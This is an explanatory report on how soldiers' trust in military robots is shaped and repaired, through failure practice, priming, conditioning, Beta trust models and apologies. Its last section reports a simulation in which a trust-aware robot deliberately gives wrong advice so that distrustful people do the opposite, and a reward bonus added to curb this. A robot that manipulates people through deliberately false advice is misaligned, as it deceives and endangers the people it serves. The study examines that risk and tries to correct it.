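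Soldiers will see a robot fail sooner if instructors take it to places where it is more likely to fail. Kraus, Payre and colleagues concluded that experience is vital for calibrating drivers' trust in automation, and that researchers should measure this experience by the range of situations a driver has met as well as the distance driven. Suppose a supply robot fails on 1 run in 100 on gravel and 1 run in 4 in mud. Twenty runs on gravel would probably produce no failures. Ten runs in mud would have a 94% chance of producing at least one, and the soldiers would also learn that mud is the problem.

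Seeing failures can also push trust too low. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* reports an experiment in which about 270 people estimated the amount of malignant cells in simulated X-ray scans, with recommendations from an assistant. The assistant was always right for some participants and right 90% of the time for the others. Those who saw it fail agreed with it less often and trusted it less. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in agreement and 2.5% of the variation in trust.

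But participants already underestimated their assistants' reliability, putting it at 77% on average when it was really 90% or 100%. More failures would have made their trust even less well calibrated. Practice with failures therefore suits soldiers who overtrust a robot, while those who undertrust it may mainly need to watch it succeed.

Staged failures can also mislead soldiers about a robot's reliability. If instructors make a robot fail in 10 of 20 training runs so that everyone gets to handle a breakdown, a soldier who goes by experience alone will conclude that it works about half the time. Instructors would have to tell soldiers how often it fails outside training.

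The Army included this kind of instruction in its exercises with armed robots. The researchers have not published the soldiers' trust scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the instruction raised or lowered trust, let alone whether it improved calibration.

### Teaching the robot in a game

Major Daniel Yurkovich of the US Marine Corps proposed that marines help teach the robots they will work with. In his paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, he argues that infantry marines will mistrust useful machines if they do not understand artificial intelligence and cannot train with it daily. Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* describes the plan.

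Each marine would receive a robot with a removable AI device and a game console. The device would start with roughly the knowledge of a marine who has just left the School of Infantry. The marine would connect it to the console and train with it in a virtual environment, then install it in the robot for a live exercise or an operation. The teaching method is interactive machine learning, in which a user tries an input, sees how the machine's behaviour changes and adjusts the next input. People with little or no technical knowledge can steer a machine this way. But even simple real-world tasks can take hundreds of hours to teach, so Yurkovich wanted to begin in a game.

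A game would solve the problem of rare failures, because a marine could get through 299 runs without breaking anything. A marine who had taught the software to cross a street would also have seen many of the ways it used to get this wrong. But the game would show only the failures that occur in the simulation, so a marine could learn how the software chooses a route and still not know that mud on the lens blinds it.

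The plan also changes the machine and the person together, so the resulting trust is hard to transfer to a different pairing. A marine who takes over a wounded colleague's robot has practised with different software. People who have spent weeks teaching a machine may also overrate it.

Yurkovich's experiment was inconclusive. Government Executive still judged that giving operators experience in shaping a robot's behaviour is probably better than handing them an unfamiliar one. That is plausible, though ordinary practice with a finished robot would also make it familiar.

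### Priming: what the soldier hears first

A few sentences read before a mission can change how much an operator trusts a machine. Clare, Cummings and Repenning tested this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (2015). One operator supervised a simulated team of uncrewed vehicles that searched an area for hostile forces and targeted them for attack. The operator set goals for the whole team, and scheduling software decided which vehicle did what. The researchers deliberately made the software imperfect, so a good operator had to step in from time to time.

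The Psychologist's *In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (2015) describes how the priming worked. The 48 participants came from the local university. During training, one group read favourable remarks by people who had used the software in an earlier experiment, such as "The system is easy to use and intuitive to work with." Another group read complaints, such as "I did not always understand decisions made by the automated scheduler." A third group read neither. Participants rated their trust in the software on a pop-up scale during the missions and filled in a questionnaire afterwards.

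The favourable remarks raised trust and the complaints lowered it. But across all participants, the groups did not differ significantly in performance, which the researchers measured by area searched, targets found, and hostile and harmless targets destroyed.

The difference appeared among people who often played computer and video games. They tended to trust the automation too much, and those who had read praise or nothing took a long time to stop doing so. Gamers who had read the complaints started out more sceptical and corrected the vehicles more often. They performed 10% better than the gamers who had read praise.

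The 10% figure should be treated with some caution. The researchers found it in a subgroup after a comparison of all participants had shown no significant effect, and with 48 people split into three groups, each group had only a handful of gamers. The figure is the difference between the two primed groups of gamers, not the gain over gamers who read nothing. The result also depended on software that deserved scepticism. If the scheduler had been excellent, the same complaints might have led gamers to interfere with good plans.

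A prime, such as praise or complaints about the software, matters most at the start. For example, suppose that praise affects an operator as much as having already seen the software make 9 good decisions out of 10, that complaints affect the operator as much as having seen it make 5 out of 10, and that the software is actually right 70% of the time.

| | After praise | After complaints |
|---|---|---|
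| Expected reliability at the start | 90% | 50% |
| After 10 real decisions, 7 of them right | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% |
| After 90 real decisions, 63 of them right | 72 ÷ 100 = 72% | 68 ÷ 100 = 68% |

After 90 decisions the two operators nearly agree, because experience has outweighed what they read. Priming is therefore most useful when a soldier must use a new robot before having time to practise. It is also most dangerous then, because the soldier has no experience with the robot to check it against.

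Clare and colleagues suggested priming operators regularly throughout missions as well as in training. In this example, repeating the complaints after every ten decisions would keep the second operator's estimate at 60% indefinitely, even though the software is right 70% of the time.

The remarks in the experiment were genuine but one-sided, and they gave participants no guidance on which of the scheduler's decisions to check. No group received a plain description of the software's weak points, so it is unclear whether priming would work better than an honest briefing. Gamers and non-gamers can both use a briefing, whereas a trainer who primes people has to know in advance who trusts the machine too much.

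### A robot that starts with team-building

The US Air Force's Human Trust and Interaction Branch sponsored a study of whether a robot's conversation could make people trust it as a teammate. In *The Trust Project*, Rivers, Lohani and colleagues (2016) at the Yale Center for Emotional Intelligence wrote a script for an on-screen robot based on RULER, a programme that teaches people to recognise, understand, label, express and regulate emotions.

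Sixty-six people, half of them women, met the robot in a virtual world. Some had a social and emotional conversation with it that was meant to build a team, while the others had a conversation of similar length and structure in which they and the robot exchanged only information.

Each person then worked with the robot on two tasks. In the first, they imagined an emergency landing on the Moon and ranked ten items, such as rope, dehydrated food and an inflatable raft, by their importance for getting home. The robot gave its own ranking, the two discussed it, and the person could then revise their own. In the second, they studied simulated satellite pictures, emails, text messages and phone conversations to identify a suspected terrorist who might be planning to bomb a public facility. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved their rankings towards the robot's.

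Trust was correlated with reliance only after the team-building conversation. In that group, people whose trust was one standard deviation higher moved about 0.6 of a standard deviation further towards the robot's view. In the information-only group, the figure was 0.004. The difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .06). The statistics imply that the analysis covered about 40 people, and Rivers and colleagues do not explain why it left out the other 26.

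The robot's program produced its ranking by rearranging the participant's own, regardless of which items were useful. For example, the item a person had put first came fourth on the robot's list. This kept the disagreement equally large for everyone, which is a sensible way to measure persuasion. But someone who had ranked the items perfectly would have heard arguments for a worse order, and the more they worsened their ranking in response, the more reliant they would have been rated. The study therefore cannot show whether team-building helps people follow good advice.

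A closer link between trust and reliance is not always desirable either. It would make questionnaires more useful, because a high score would then predict what a soldier does, which it did not among the Army pilots in the simulator. But a soldier who overrates a robot would also be more likely to act on the mistake. Rivers and colleagues did not publish a comparison of the two groups' average trust or reliance, so the conversation may have increased neither.

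People who had the conversation did report more confidence in their ability to cope with the stress of the task, rating it 4.20 on average, compared with 3.76 in the other group (*d* = 0.67). That confidence could help a frightened soldier, but the robot was equally capable in both groups.

People also trusted the robot more if they believed physiological sensors helped it connect with and support them. This belief accounted for 10% of the variation in trust in the Moon task and 44% in the intelligence task. The belief was somewhat stronger after the friendly conversation, but again the difference was marginal (*p* = .06). It improves calibration only if the sensors actually help, and a persuasive script could encourage it even if they don't.

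Rivers and colleagues argued that a period of joint social and emotional training for people and machines is the best setting for calibrating trust. Their experiment did not test calibration, which would have required one robot that gave good advice, another that gave bad advice, and a check on whether the conversation helped people tell them apart.

### Pairing a robot with pleasant things

Evaluative conditioning changes how much someone likes a thing by repeatedly pairing it with things the person already likes or dislikes. In a 1958 experiment, people saw nationality names on a screen while the experimenter read words aloud. The experimenter always paired one of two names, "Dutch" or "Swedish", with pleasant words such as "gift", and the other with unpleasant words such as "failure". People later rated the name paired with pleasant words more highly.

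Olson and Fazio (2001), in *Implicit Attitude Formation Through Classical Conditioning*, tried to produce the same effect without people noticing the pairs. Jones, Olson and Fazio, in *Evaluative Conditioning*, explain how their "surveillance" procedure works:

1. The researchers choose two cartoon characters that people do not know and have no feelings about.
2. They ask each participant to act as a security guard, watching a screen and pressing a key whenever a particular target character appears.
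3. Words and pictures flash past, at about a second and a half per trial. Most have nothing to do with the experiment's real purpose.
4. In 40 of the 430 trials, one of the two neutral characters appears. One always comes with something pleasant, such as puppies or the word "awesome", and the other with something unpleasant, such as a cockroach or the word "awful". Each character appears 20 times, with a different item every time.
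5. The researchers then ask participants how much they like the two characters, and finally what they noticed.

People preferred the character that had appeared with pleasant items, both when they rated the characters and in a reaction-time test like the one that compared two reconnaissance robots. On average, they could not say which items had appeared with which character.

Jones and colleagues think that people misattribute their feelings. On their account, the pictures of puppies give a person a little pleasure, which the person unknowingly credits to the cartoon shown beside the puppies. The researchers compare this with a telephone survey in which people called on sunny days said they were more satisfied with their lives than people called on rainy days. The effect disappeared when the interviewer mentioned the weather before asking. If conditioning works in the same way, telling soldiers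 what the pictures are for might weaken it.

The procedure can also shift attitudes that people already hold. In a later experiment, Olson and Fazio paired photographs of Black people with positive items and photographs of white people with negative ones. On a reaction-time test, participants then responded more positively to Black faces than to white ones, while the control group did the opposite. The pairings still had an effect two days later. To condition trust in a robot, a trainer would presumably use its photograph in place of the cartoon character in the earlier experiment.

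But the effect is unreliable. Jones and colleagues call it "seemingly ephemeral" in their own laboratories and note many failures to produce it elsewhere. Moran and colleagues (2021), in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, repeated the original experiment with 1,478 adults. They found a small effect when they used the original definition of noticing the pairings to exclude people who had noticed them, but no effect under three other definitions. A reanalysis of their data, *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?*, concluded that nobody has convincingly shown that the task can change attitudes without awareness.

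If the effect depends on people who notice the pairings, the method would be hard to use secretly. Soldiers would see pictures of a robot next to puppies, work out what the trainer wanted and perhaps resent it.

### Implicit attitudes as a "lever"

In *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013) studied implicit attitudes towards automation, the kind that reaction-time tests measure. People may be unable to say accurately why they trust a machine, and Merritt and colleagues proposed that implicit attitudes might serve "as a lever to effectively calibrate trust".

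Evaluative conditioning would be one way to pull that lever, but several things would have to go right. The pairings would have to change the soldier's implicit attitude to the robot, the attitude would have to change trust, and trust would have to change reliance. If each step had a correlation of 0.5, which is generous, and there were no other route between them, the correlation between the first and the last would be

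0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

Squaring this gives less than 2% of the variation in reliance.

The evidence for the later steps is not encouraging. *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test* (Karpinski and Hilton, 2001) reports three studies of attitudes in general, in which exposing people to new associations changed their scores on a reaction-time test but not the attitudes they stated. One of the studies also compared both measures with what people did, and only the stated attitudes predicted behaviour. A trainer could therefore change a soldier's score without changing the soldier's conduct.

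Even if such a method worked, it would calibrate trust only crudely. It could raise or lower a soldier's liking for the whole robot, as a dose of oxytocin raised men's trust in an avatar, but it could not single out the functions that deserve more or less trust. The trainer would also need to know how far each soldier's trust was from the right level, and could then simply tell the soldier instead.

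Soldiers also experience good and bad events alongside robots in ordinary service, and some of the troops' fondness for Boomer may well have come from conditioning. But unlike a photograph of a robot next to a puppy, those events show how well the robot works.

More open attempts to improve people's attitudes to robots can also misfire. *Diversity Training With Robots* reports a test in which taking a robot's perspective backfired, while suppressing stereotypes about robots made attitudes less negative.

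### Rifle drills and automatic responses

Operant conditioning trains a response by rewarding it, or punishing its absence, until it becomes automatic. The best-known military example is rifle training with pop-up targets. Recruits know what the training is for, so it is more open than the surveillance task. It can still bypass judgement, because soldiers are meant to respond without stopping to think.

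*TRAINFIRE I* (McFann, Hammes and Taylor, 1955) describes the Army research behind a new marksmanship course. Recruits had mainly learned to shoot at clearly visible targets at known distances. The new course used olive-drab silhouettes that appeared briefly, at irregular intervals and unknown ranges, and dropped when hit, so recruits knew at once whether they had hit the target. The researchers tested 270 recruits from the old and new courses. The new course took 74 hours instead of 90 and used 34 fewer rounds per person, and its recruits were better at both detecting and hitting targets.

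Sheepdog Tip of the Day's *Before Combat tip 122* explains how such training fits the theory of the psychologist B. F. Skinner. The pop-up target is the stimulus and the shot is the response. The falling target gives immediate feedback, and soldiers later earn badges, praise or a three-day pass for their hits.

Dave Grossman, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, makes a much larger claim for this training in *On Killing*. He writes that only 15 to 25% of American combat infantry were willing to fire their rifles in the Second World War, and that conditioning then overcame soldiers' reluctance to kill, raising the share to about 50% in Korea and more than 90% in Vietnam. In *Before Combat tip 63*, an excerpt from a later book, he compares the training to fire drills for schoolchildren and flight simulators for pilots. He calls conditioning the only technique that reliably works on a frightened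 person.

The early figures come from the journalist S. L. A. Marshall, who interviewed groups of soldiers after battles, and historians doubt that he ever counted who had fired. If the claim were right, it would be striking evidence that an army can train away a deep reluctance, and some planners might hope to do the same with reluctance to rely on machines.

Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall’s Men Against Fire*, interviewed Frank Brennan, an officer who had escorted Marshall to several of these sessions in Korea in 1953. Brennan thought the sessions were good at reconstructing a battle. But Marshall took only brief notes, and the question of who had fired came up incidentally. Another officer, who had accompanied Marshall in Europe, could not recall it coming up at all. Chambers concluded that the figure of one in four "was probably a guess". Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the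 Ratio of Fire*, draws on Canadian experience and argues that it is premature to apply Marshall's findings to soldiers in general.

The dates also count against part of Grossman's account. McFann and colleagues tested their course in the autumn of 1954, more than a year after the fighting in Korea ended, so the course cannot explain a rise in firing between the Second World War and Korea. Soldiers in Vietnam trained after that, but they also fought in different terrain with different weapons, which could have affected how often they fired.

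McFann and colleagues' own result does not depend on Marshall, and it is good evidence that realistic practice with instant feedback improves a skill. However, they measured whether recruits could find and hit a plywood silhouette, which does not show whether someone is willing to shoot a person.

No armed force is publicly known to use evaluative or operant conditioning to make soldiers trust robots, but an operant program would be easy to design. Soldiers could run hundreds of short drills in which a robot flags a threat, and earn points for acting on the alert within two seconds.

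The scoring would affect what soldiers learned from the drills. If every quick response to an alert earned a point, soldiers would learn to obey the robot whether it was right or wrong. Instructors could instead give a point only for following a correct alert or rejecting a false one. But if the robot were right in 95 drills out of 100, a soldier who always obeyed would still earn 95 points and have little reason to check. To make checking worthwhile, instructors would have to add more false alerts or deduct many points for obeying one.

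The older marksmanship course had included some targets marked as friendly, and McFann and colleagues objected that these introduced "a hesitancy factor of questionable value". When a robot picks out targets, hesitation gives the soldier time to notice a mistake. A drill that rewarded only speed would train soldiers to act like the pilots who shut down an engine because of a single fire alert.

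## Trust after an error, and robots that track trust during a mission

A robot will sometimes fail on a mission, however well soldiers have trained with it, and they then have to decide how much to trust it for the rest of the day. Researchers have built mathematical models of how trust falls and recovers, and have tested what a robot can say after an error. Some also want robots to estimate a person's trust during the mission and act on the estimate. In one simulation, this led a robot to deliberately give bad advice.

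### Why a failure costs more than a success earns

Trust usually falls further after one failure than it rises after one success. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured both changes in a memory test. Their 75 participants studied 150 pictures and then tried to pick out the familiar picture in each of 40 pairs. They chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation and chose again. Depending on the group, the aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. On average, correct recommendations raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points, and wrong ones lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

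The larger drop does not in itself show that people overreact. An aid that is right 80% of the time succeeds four times for every failure, so for trust to hold steady, each failure has to lower it about four times as much as each success raises it. The final level of trust is better evidence of whether people overreact. After 40 rounds, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. All three ratings are below the aid's accuracy, although a trust rating of 74 may not mean that someone expects the aid to be right 74% of the time.

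Participants' trust in the aid also depended on whether their final answer was right. When they first chose correctly and the aid then gave wrong advice, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the wrong answer but by only 3.7 if they kept the right one. The aid was equally wrong in both cases. A soldier may likewise lose less trust in a robot that misses a mine if nobody steps on it, even though the robot is just as likely to miss the next one.

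Some people don't react more strongly to failure than to success. In Williams, Chapman and colleagues' (2025) *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, 51 people supervised a simulated swarm of robots that searched for survivors, and reported whenever their trust rose or fell. The researchers fitted an equation to each person's reports and grouped people whose trust changed in similar ways. About 59% gained and lost trust at similar rates, 33% lost it quickly and regained it slowly, and 8% did the opposite. The last group contained only about four people, so its share of the wider population is very uncertain.

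### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a running tally of good and bad experiences. The tally has two numbers, *a* for good experiences and *b* for bad ones, and

expected trust = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

The two numbers, *a* and *b*, define a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 (no trust) and 1 (complete trust), which gives the model its name. Their starting values represent what the person expected before using the robot. Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a usually larger weight to *b*.

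In this illustration, both numbers start at 2, a success has a weight of 1 and a failure has a weight of 3:

| Event | *a* | *b* | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first task | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Eight successes | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| One failure | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Fifteen more successes | 25 | 5 | 0.83 |

One failure undoes the work of many successes for two reasons. The failure counts three times as much as a success, and it also contradicts a good record. The number of successes needed to return to the earlier level is

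(failure weight ÷ success weight) × (*a* ÷ *b* before the failure) = 3 × (10 ÷ 2) = 15.

Even if failures and successes had equal weights, the person would need five successes to recover from one failure. The arithmetic is the same as in Laplace's rule, which is the Beta model with every starting value and weight set to 1.

When a robot has a longer record of success, a failure lowers trust less, but trust takes longer to recover fully. After 80 successes instead of eight, trust would be 0.98, and one failure would lower it only to 0.94. The robot would then need 123 more successes to get back to 0.98.

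The model also implies that some people will never trust a good robot enough. If a robot succeeds with probability *r*, expected trust eventually settles at

(*r* × success weight) ÷ (*r* × success weight + (1 − *r*) × failure weight).

With the weights in the illustration, trust in a robot that works 90% of the time settles at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. If trust means the success rate a person expects, this person undertrusts the robot, and more practice only reinforces the mistake. Telling the person the robot's actual record might help more.

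### How well the model predicts people's ratings

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people in a simulated surveillance mission. The participants steered four drones with a joystick and checked the drones' pictures for threats, while an imperfect detector raised alerts. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The researchers fitted the model to data from 38 people and used it to predict the remaining person's ratings, and repeated this for each participant.

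The model's typical error was 0.072, or about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, although Guo and Yang had modified them to use only the robot's performance and not the person's actions.

This accuracy depended on asking people how much they trusted the drones. The model had each new person's ratings for the first ten trials and then for every tenth trial. The error fell to 0.059 with a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Trust tends to level off with experience, so a program that repeated the person's last rating might also have done quite well, but the researchers compared their model only with the two older ones.

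The model did not fit everyone. Most people's trust followed the drones' performance and then settled, as the model predicts. Guo and Yang call a second group "oscillators" because their trust kept swinging widely. Four "disbelievers" reported almost no trust throughout, however well the drones performed. More data on a robot's successes would not help a program predict the trust of someone who ignores those successes.

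The tally also needs a record of when the robot was right, which a real patrol may not provide. The model represents trust in the robot as a single number, so it cannot represent a soldier who trusts the robot on gravel but not in mud. Engineers could keep a separate tally for each kind of ground, but each would then be based on fewer missions.

Soldiers also hear about failures they did not see. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams by letting each person's trust in a robot change with teammates' reports as well as direct experience. It assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully.

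### What a robot can say after an error

Psychologists took most methods of trust repair from research on how people reconcile after letting each other down. An apology can combine several of them, such as admitting the error, explaining it, expressing regret and promising to do better. The table uses the example of a robot that has just missed a mine.

| Method | What the robot might say | What the soldier learns about its performance |
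|---|---|---|
| Admission | "My report was wrong." | The robot has registered the error |
| Explanation | "Mud covered my camera." | When the error might happen again |
| Expression of regret | "I am sorry." | Nothing |
| Promise | "It will not happen again." | Nothing, unless someone has fixed the cause |
| Denial | "My camera was working." | Useful if true, dangerous if false |

Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021), in *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, compared expressing regret with explaining the error as ways for a robot to repair trust. In a game like a first-person shooter, 66 participants, mostly students, had to return to base with a robot that warned them of enemies. At one point the robot reported that the way was clear, but an enemy appeared. It then told every participant that its advice had been wrong. Some also heard that it was "really sorry", some heard that its classifier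 had been misled because the enemy was carrying an ally's weapon, and some heard both.

Trust recovered significantly only among people who heard both an expression of regret and an explanation. Regret alone had a borderline effect (*p* = 0.056), and an explanation alone had no significant effect. Some participants said afterwards that the explanation reassured them, while others said it made them suspicious because it showed how easily the robot could be fooled.

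This is weak evidence that saying sorry restores trust. By chance, the group that later heard both regret and an explanation had already lost more trust than the groups that heard only one, before the robot's messages differed. People with unusually low scores tend to move back towards the average anyway. By the end, people who had heard neither message trusted the robot more than those who had heard both. None of the messages affected how willing people were to follow the robot's next piece of advice.

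Soldiers may respond differently from students. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, showed 64 civilians and 65 military personnel videos of a house search in which a small drone flew ahead and reported whether each floor was safe. It reported that the second floor was safe, but the searcher then encountered a thief or a smoking bomb that failed to explode. Half the participants then heard the drone attribute the error to a faulty camera or sensor signal and say, "I am sorry this put you in danger."

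Among the civilians, trust recovered by 0.80 points on a six-point scale after the apology and by 0.34 points without it. Among the military personnel, trust recovered by 0.73 points on average, and the apology made no significant difference. Some of them explained that soldiers readily say "I was wrong" or "I misjudged the situation", but rarely "I am sorry". A plain admission of error might therefore work better than an apology for an army's robots. However, Kox and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, and a significant effect in only one group does not prove that the groups differ.

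Having the drone state its uncertainty before the error helped more consistently. In one of the two houses each person saw, the drone gave its level of certainty with its advice, such as "70% certainty" that a floor was clear. Both civilians and military personnel trusted the drone slightly more overall when it did this. Among civilians, trust also fell less after the error, which is reasonable because advice given with 70% certainty should be wrong about three times in ten.

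A robot may also lose trust without making a mistake. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a wrong assessment, such as failing to detect a threat, from a choice with a drawback, such as taking the faster route instead of the safer one. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a choice of this kind. In a firefighting game, 38 people called for a robot's help, but it was leading someone else out of the building and kept them waiting for 30 seconds. Half saw the message "I'm busy," and the others saw an explanation that the robot had to help someone evacuate first.

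| Trust from 1 to 10 | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial loss of trust, but trust then recovered almost completely, and the difference at the end was statistically significant. The players kept working with the robot after the refusal, which gave them evidence that it would still help. The explanation is a good example of trust repair that informs, because the robot had a sound reason to refuse that the players could not see.

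A longer questionnaire, Schaefer's percentage scale, gave less support. Trust fell by 5.79 points between the start and end of the study with the explanation and by 6.35 points without it. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the fall without the explanation was statistically significant, but the two falls are almost the same size.

A robot that apologises may improve people's feelings about it more than their view of its ability. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot apologised with a sad face after failing. The apology recovered 44% of the lost trust in a delivery task and 38% in an information task, but it mainly changed how people rated the robot's communication. The researchers recommend that robots correct the error as well as apologise.

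Promises are riskier. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot promised to improve and then failed again, and trust fell further than if it had not responded to the first failure. A promise is more useful if it comes with evidence. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), one robot's longer explanation is that a smudge on its cameras caused the mistake and that a staff member has since cleaned the lens. This gives people a reason to expect better performance, provided that someone did clean the lens.

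Evidence conflicts on whether a robot can restore trust by denying responsibility for an error. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that denial can work less well than saying nothing. Kox and colleagues cite research in which denial worked better than an apology when people doubted the robot's integrity, but worse when they doubted its competence. In a navigation task that Webb and colleagues describe, the explanation that blamed outside factors restored the most trust. A manufacturer could exploit this by having its robot blame the weather for every failure. Soldiers would then keep trusting the robot in good weather, even though it was no safer than in bad weather.

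Researchers also disagree about when a robot should apologize. One experiment found that apologies worked only if the robot made them when the person next had to decide whether to trust it, while a later review found that they work better soon after the error. According to Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Esterwood and Robert found that apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully after three violations. That limit may protect people, since a robot that has failed three times may not deserve renewed trust.

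In Kalluri's simulation, higher trust did not always mean better performance. In the scenario with an unreliable robot, the team completed only 33.4% of its tasks but had the highest trust of any scenario, at 73.2. The scenario with the lowest trust, at 38.2, had the highest productivity. No people took part, so these figures follow from Kalluri's assumptions about how trust changes.

### Managing trust during a mission

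A robot could watch for changes in trust throughout a mission instead of waiting for a failure and then apologising. Webb and Hunt (2026) propose such a system in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*. Their work covers high-risk missions, mainly emergencies such as search and rescue, though they also mention defence. The system is still an outline. Researchers have studied its parts separately, but nobody has yet shown that they work together.

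Before the mission, team members fill in a questionnaire about the robots. They also receive "trust priming", which here mainly means learning how the robots make decisions and where they may fail. This is closer to an honest briefing than to the one-sided remarks the MIT researchers used. The team also agrees on when a robot may act alone and when it must hand a decision to a person.

During the mission, the robot estimates trust from what people do, because a pop-up questionnaire would distract them in a burning building. It might infer that trust was falling if a teammate gave it fewer tasks, watched it more closely, overrode it more often or kept further away. Webb and Hunt also propose measuring how closely people and robots coordinate their movements. In an experiment with 22 people and two wheeled robots, the researchers deliberately interrupted communication with the robots. One participant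 said afterwards, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Changes in trust were correlated with how well a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most.

A statistical network would combine these clues into a probability that trust was high or low. The robot would keep one estimate of how much each teammate trusts it and another of how far it can rely on each teammate. If a teammate's trust was too low for the next task, the system could respond in several ways:

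- The robot explains or apologises, or performs a task successfully.
- A person takes more control, so that the task requires less trust in the robot.
- The team gives the task to someone else.

If people trust the robot too much, it can warn them that it may not be able to do the next task. After the mission, the team compares the trust estimates with the records and asks whether different responses would have worked better.

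Webb and Hunt aim for trust that is "good enough" for the task, an approach they call satisficing. In the Beta example, trust had fallen to 0.67. If the next job, mapping an empty building, required trust of only 0.60, the team could carry on at once. A job that required 0.75 would have to wait for five more successes, and one that required 0.83 would have to wait for all fifteen. Flying near civilians might require more trust than any robot could earn during the mission, in which case a person would have to fly the robot or supervise it closely.

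Handing control back is the safest of these responses if the person is ready to take over. Unlike an apology, it reduces the harm a faulty robot can do, even when nobody knows why it failed. But a firefighter who has been busy elsewhere may not know where the robot is or what its sensors have detected. The robot would have to pass on that information along with the controls.

Like other behavioural measures of trust, the clues a robot uses can be misleading. If a soldier stood further away because the robot was in the line of fire, the system might misread this as distrust and interrupt with an unnecessary apology. The system also has to track the robot's competence, because repairing every fall in trust would undo the caution that soldiers had rightly learned from a failing robot.

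### How a simulated robot came to manipulate trust

A robot that can predict how people respond to its advice can also exploit their responses. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found that a program did this in a simulation partly funded by the Army Research Laboratory. The program's only goal was to complete a mission quickly with as little injury as possible.

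In the simulation, a person and a robot search 15 sites in a town. The robot scans each site first and recommends whether the person should put on protective gear, which is heavy and slows the search. The table combines time lost and injuries into one penalty score, using values that Guo and colleagues chose.

| | Gear on | Gear off |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

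With these costs, the person should wear the gear whenever the chance of a threat is above about 47%.

The robot tracks the person's trust with the Beta model. Each recommendation that turns out right adds 10 to *a*, and each one that turns out wrong adds 20 to *b*. The person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust. Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what the person does when they don't follow it. Under the "disuse" model, they ignore the robot and rely on intelligence received before the mission. Under the "reverse psychology" model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

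Suppose trust is only 0.25, the chance of a threat is 90% and the person uses reverse psychology. Wearing the gear has an expected cost of about 60, and leaving it off costs about 100. If the robot recommends the gear, the person wears it only a quarter of the time, so the expected cost is

(0.25 × 60) + (0.75 × 100) = 90.

If the robot advises against the gear, the person wears it three-quarters of the time, and the expected cost falls to

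(0.75 × 60) + (0.25 × 100) = 70.

Bad advice therefore protects the person better than good advice. The program gets this result by comparing expected losses, without being instructed to deceive anyone.

The program can steer a person who obeys 10% of the time as easily as one who obeys 90% of the time, by reversing its advice. It also plans ahead. If it advises against the gear and there is a threat, trust falls further because the advice was wrong. The person then does the opposite even more reliably, which makes the next reversed advice more effective.

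When trust is near 0.50, advice has almost no influence because the person is about equally likely to follow it or do the opposite. The program can gain influence by raising or lowering trust, but lowering it is faster because a wrong recommendation changes trust more than a right one. The program therefore deliberately gives bad advice, even when trust is slightly above 0.50, so that a doubtful person will reliably do the opposite of what it recommends.

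To discourage this, Guo and colleagues added a bonus to the program's reward at each site where its recommendation matched whether a threat was there:

new reward = mission reward + bonus for a correct recommendation.

The bonus is worth about 30 at the first site, so that the robot builds trust while there is still time to use it, and shrinks to almost nothing by the fifteenth. Guo and colleagues did not want the program simply to maximise trust, which earlier research had found could harm a team's performance. The robot earns the bonus only by being right, so it cannot get it through flattery. But at the last site, the program still reverses its advice if trust is low.

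The table shows the average results of 10,000 simulated missions in which the robot was accurate but trust started at only 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

| What the robot assumes a distrustful person does | What the person does | Score without bonus | Score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite | The opposite | −768 | −833 |
| The opposite | Uses own judgement | −809 | −763 |
| Uses own judgement | Uses own judgement | −711 | −713 |
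| Uses own judgement | The opposite | −878 | −877 |

When people really did the opposite, the bonus raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 but made the mission score about 8% worse. When the robot wrongly expected people to do the opposite, the bonus improved the score. If trust started at 0.67, the bonus hardly worsened the score.

The manipulation disappeared when the robot assumed that people who distrust it use their own judgement. Bad advice then has no benefit, because nobody responds by doing the opposite. This assumption seems more realistic for soldiers. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes use reverse psychology with each other, but their study had no human participants, so it does not show that anyone treats a robot this way.

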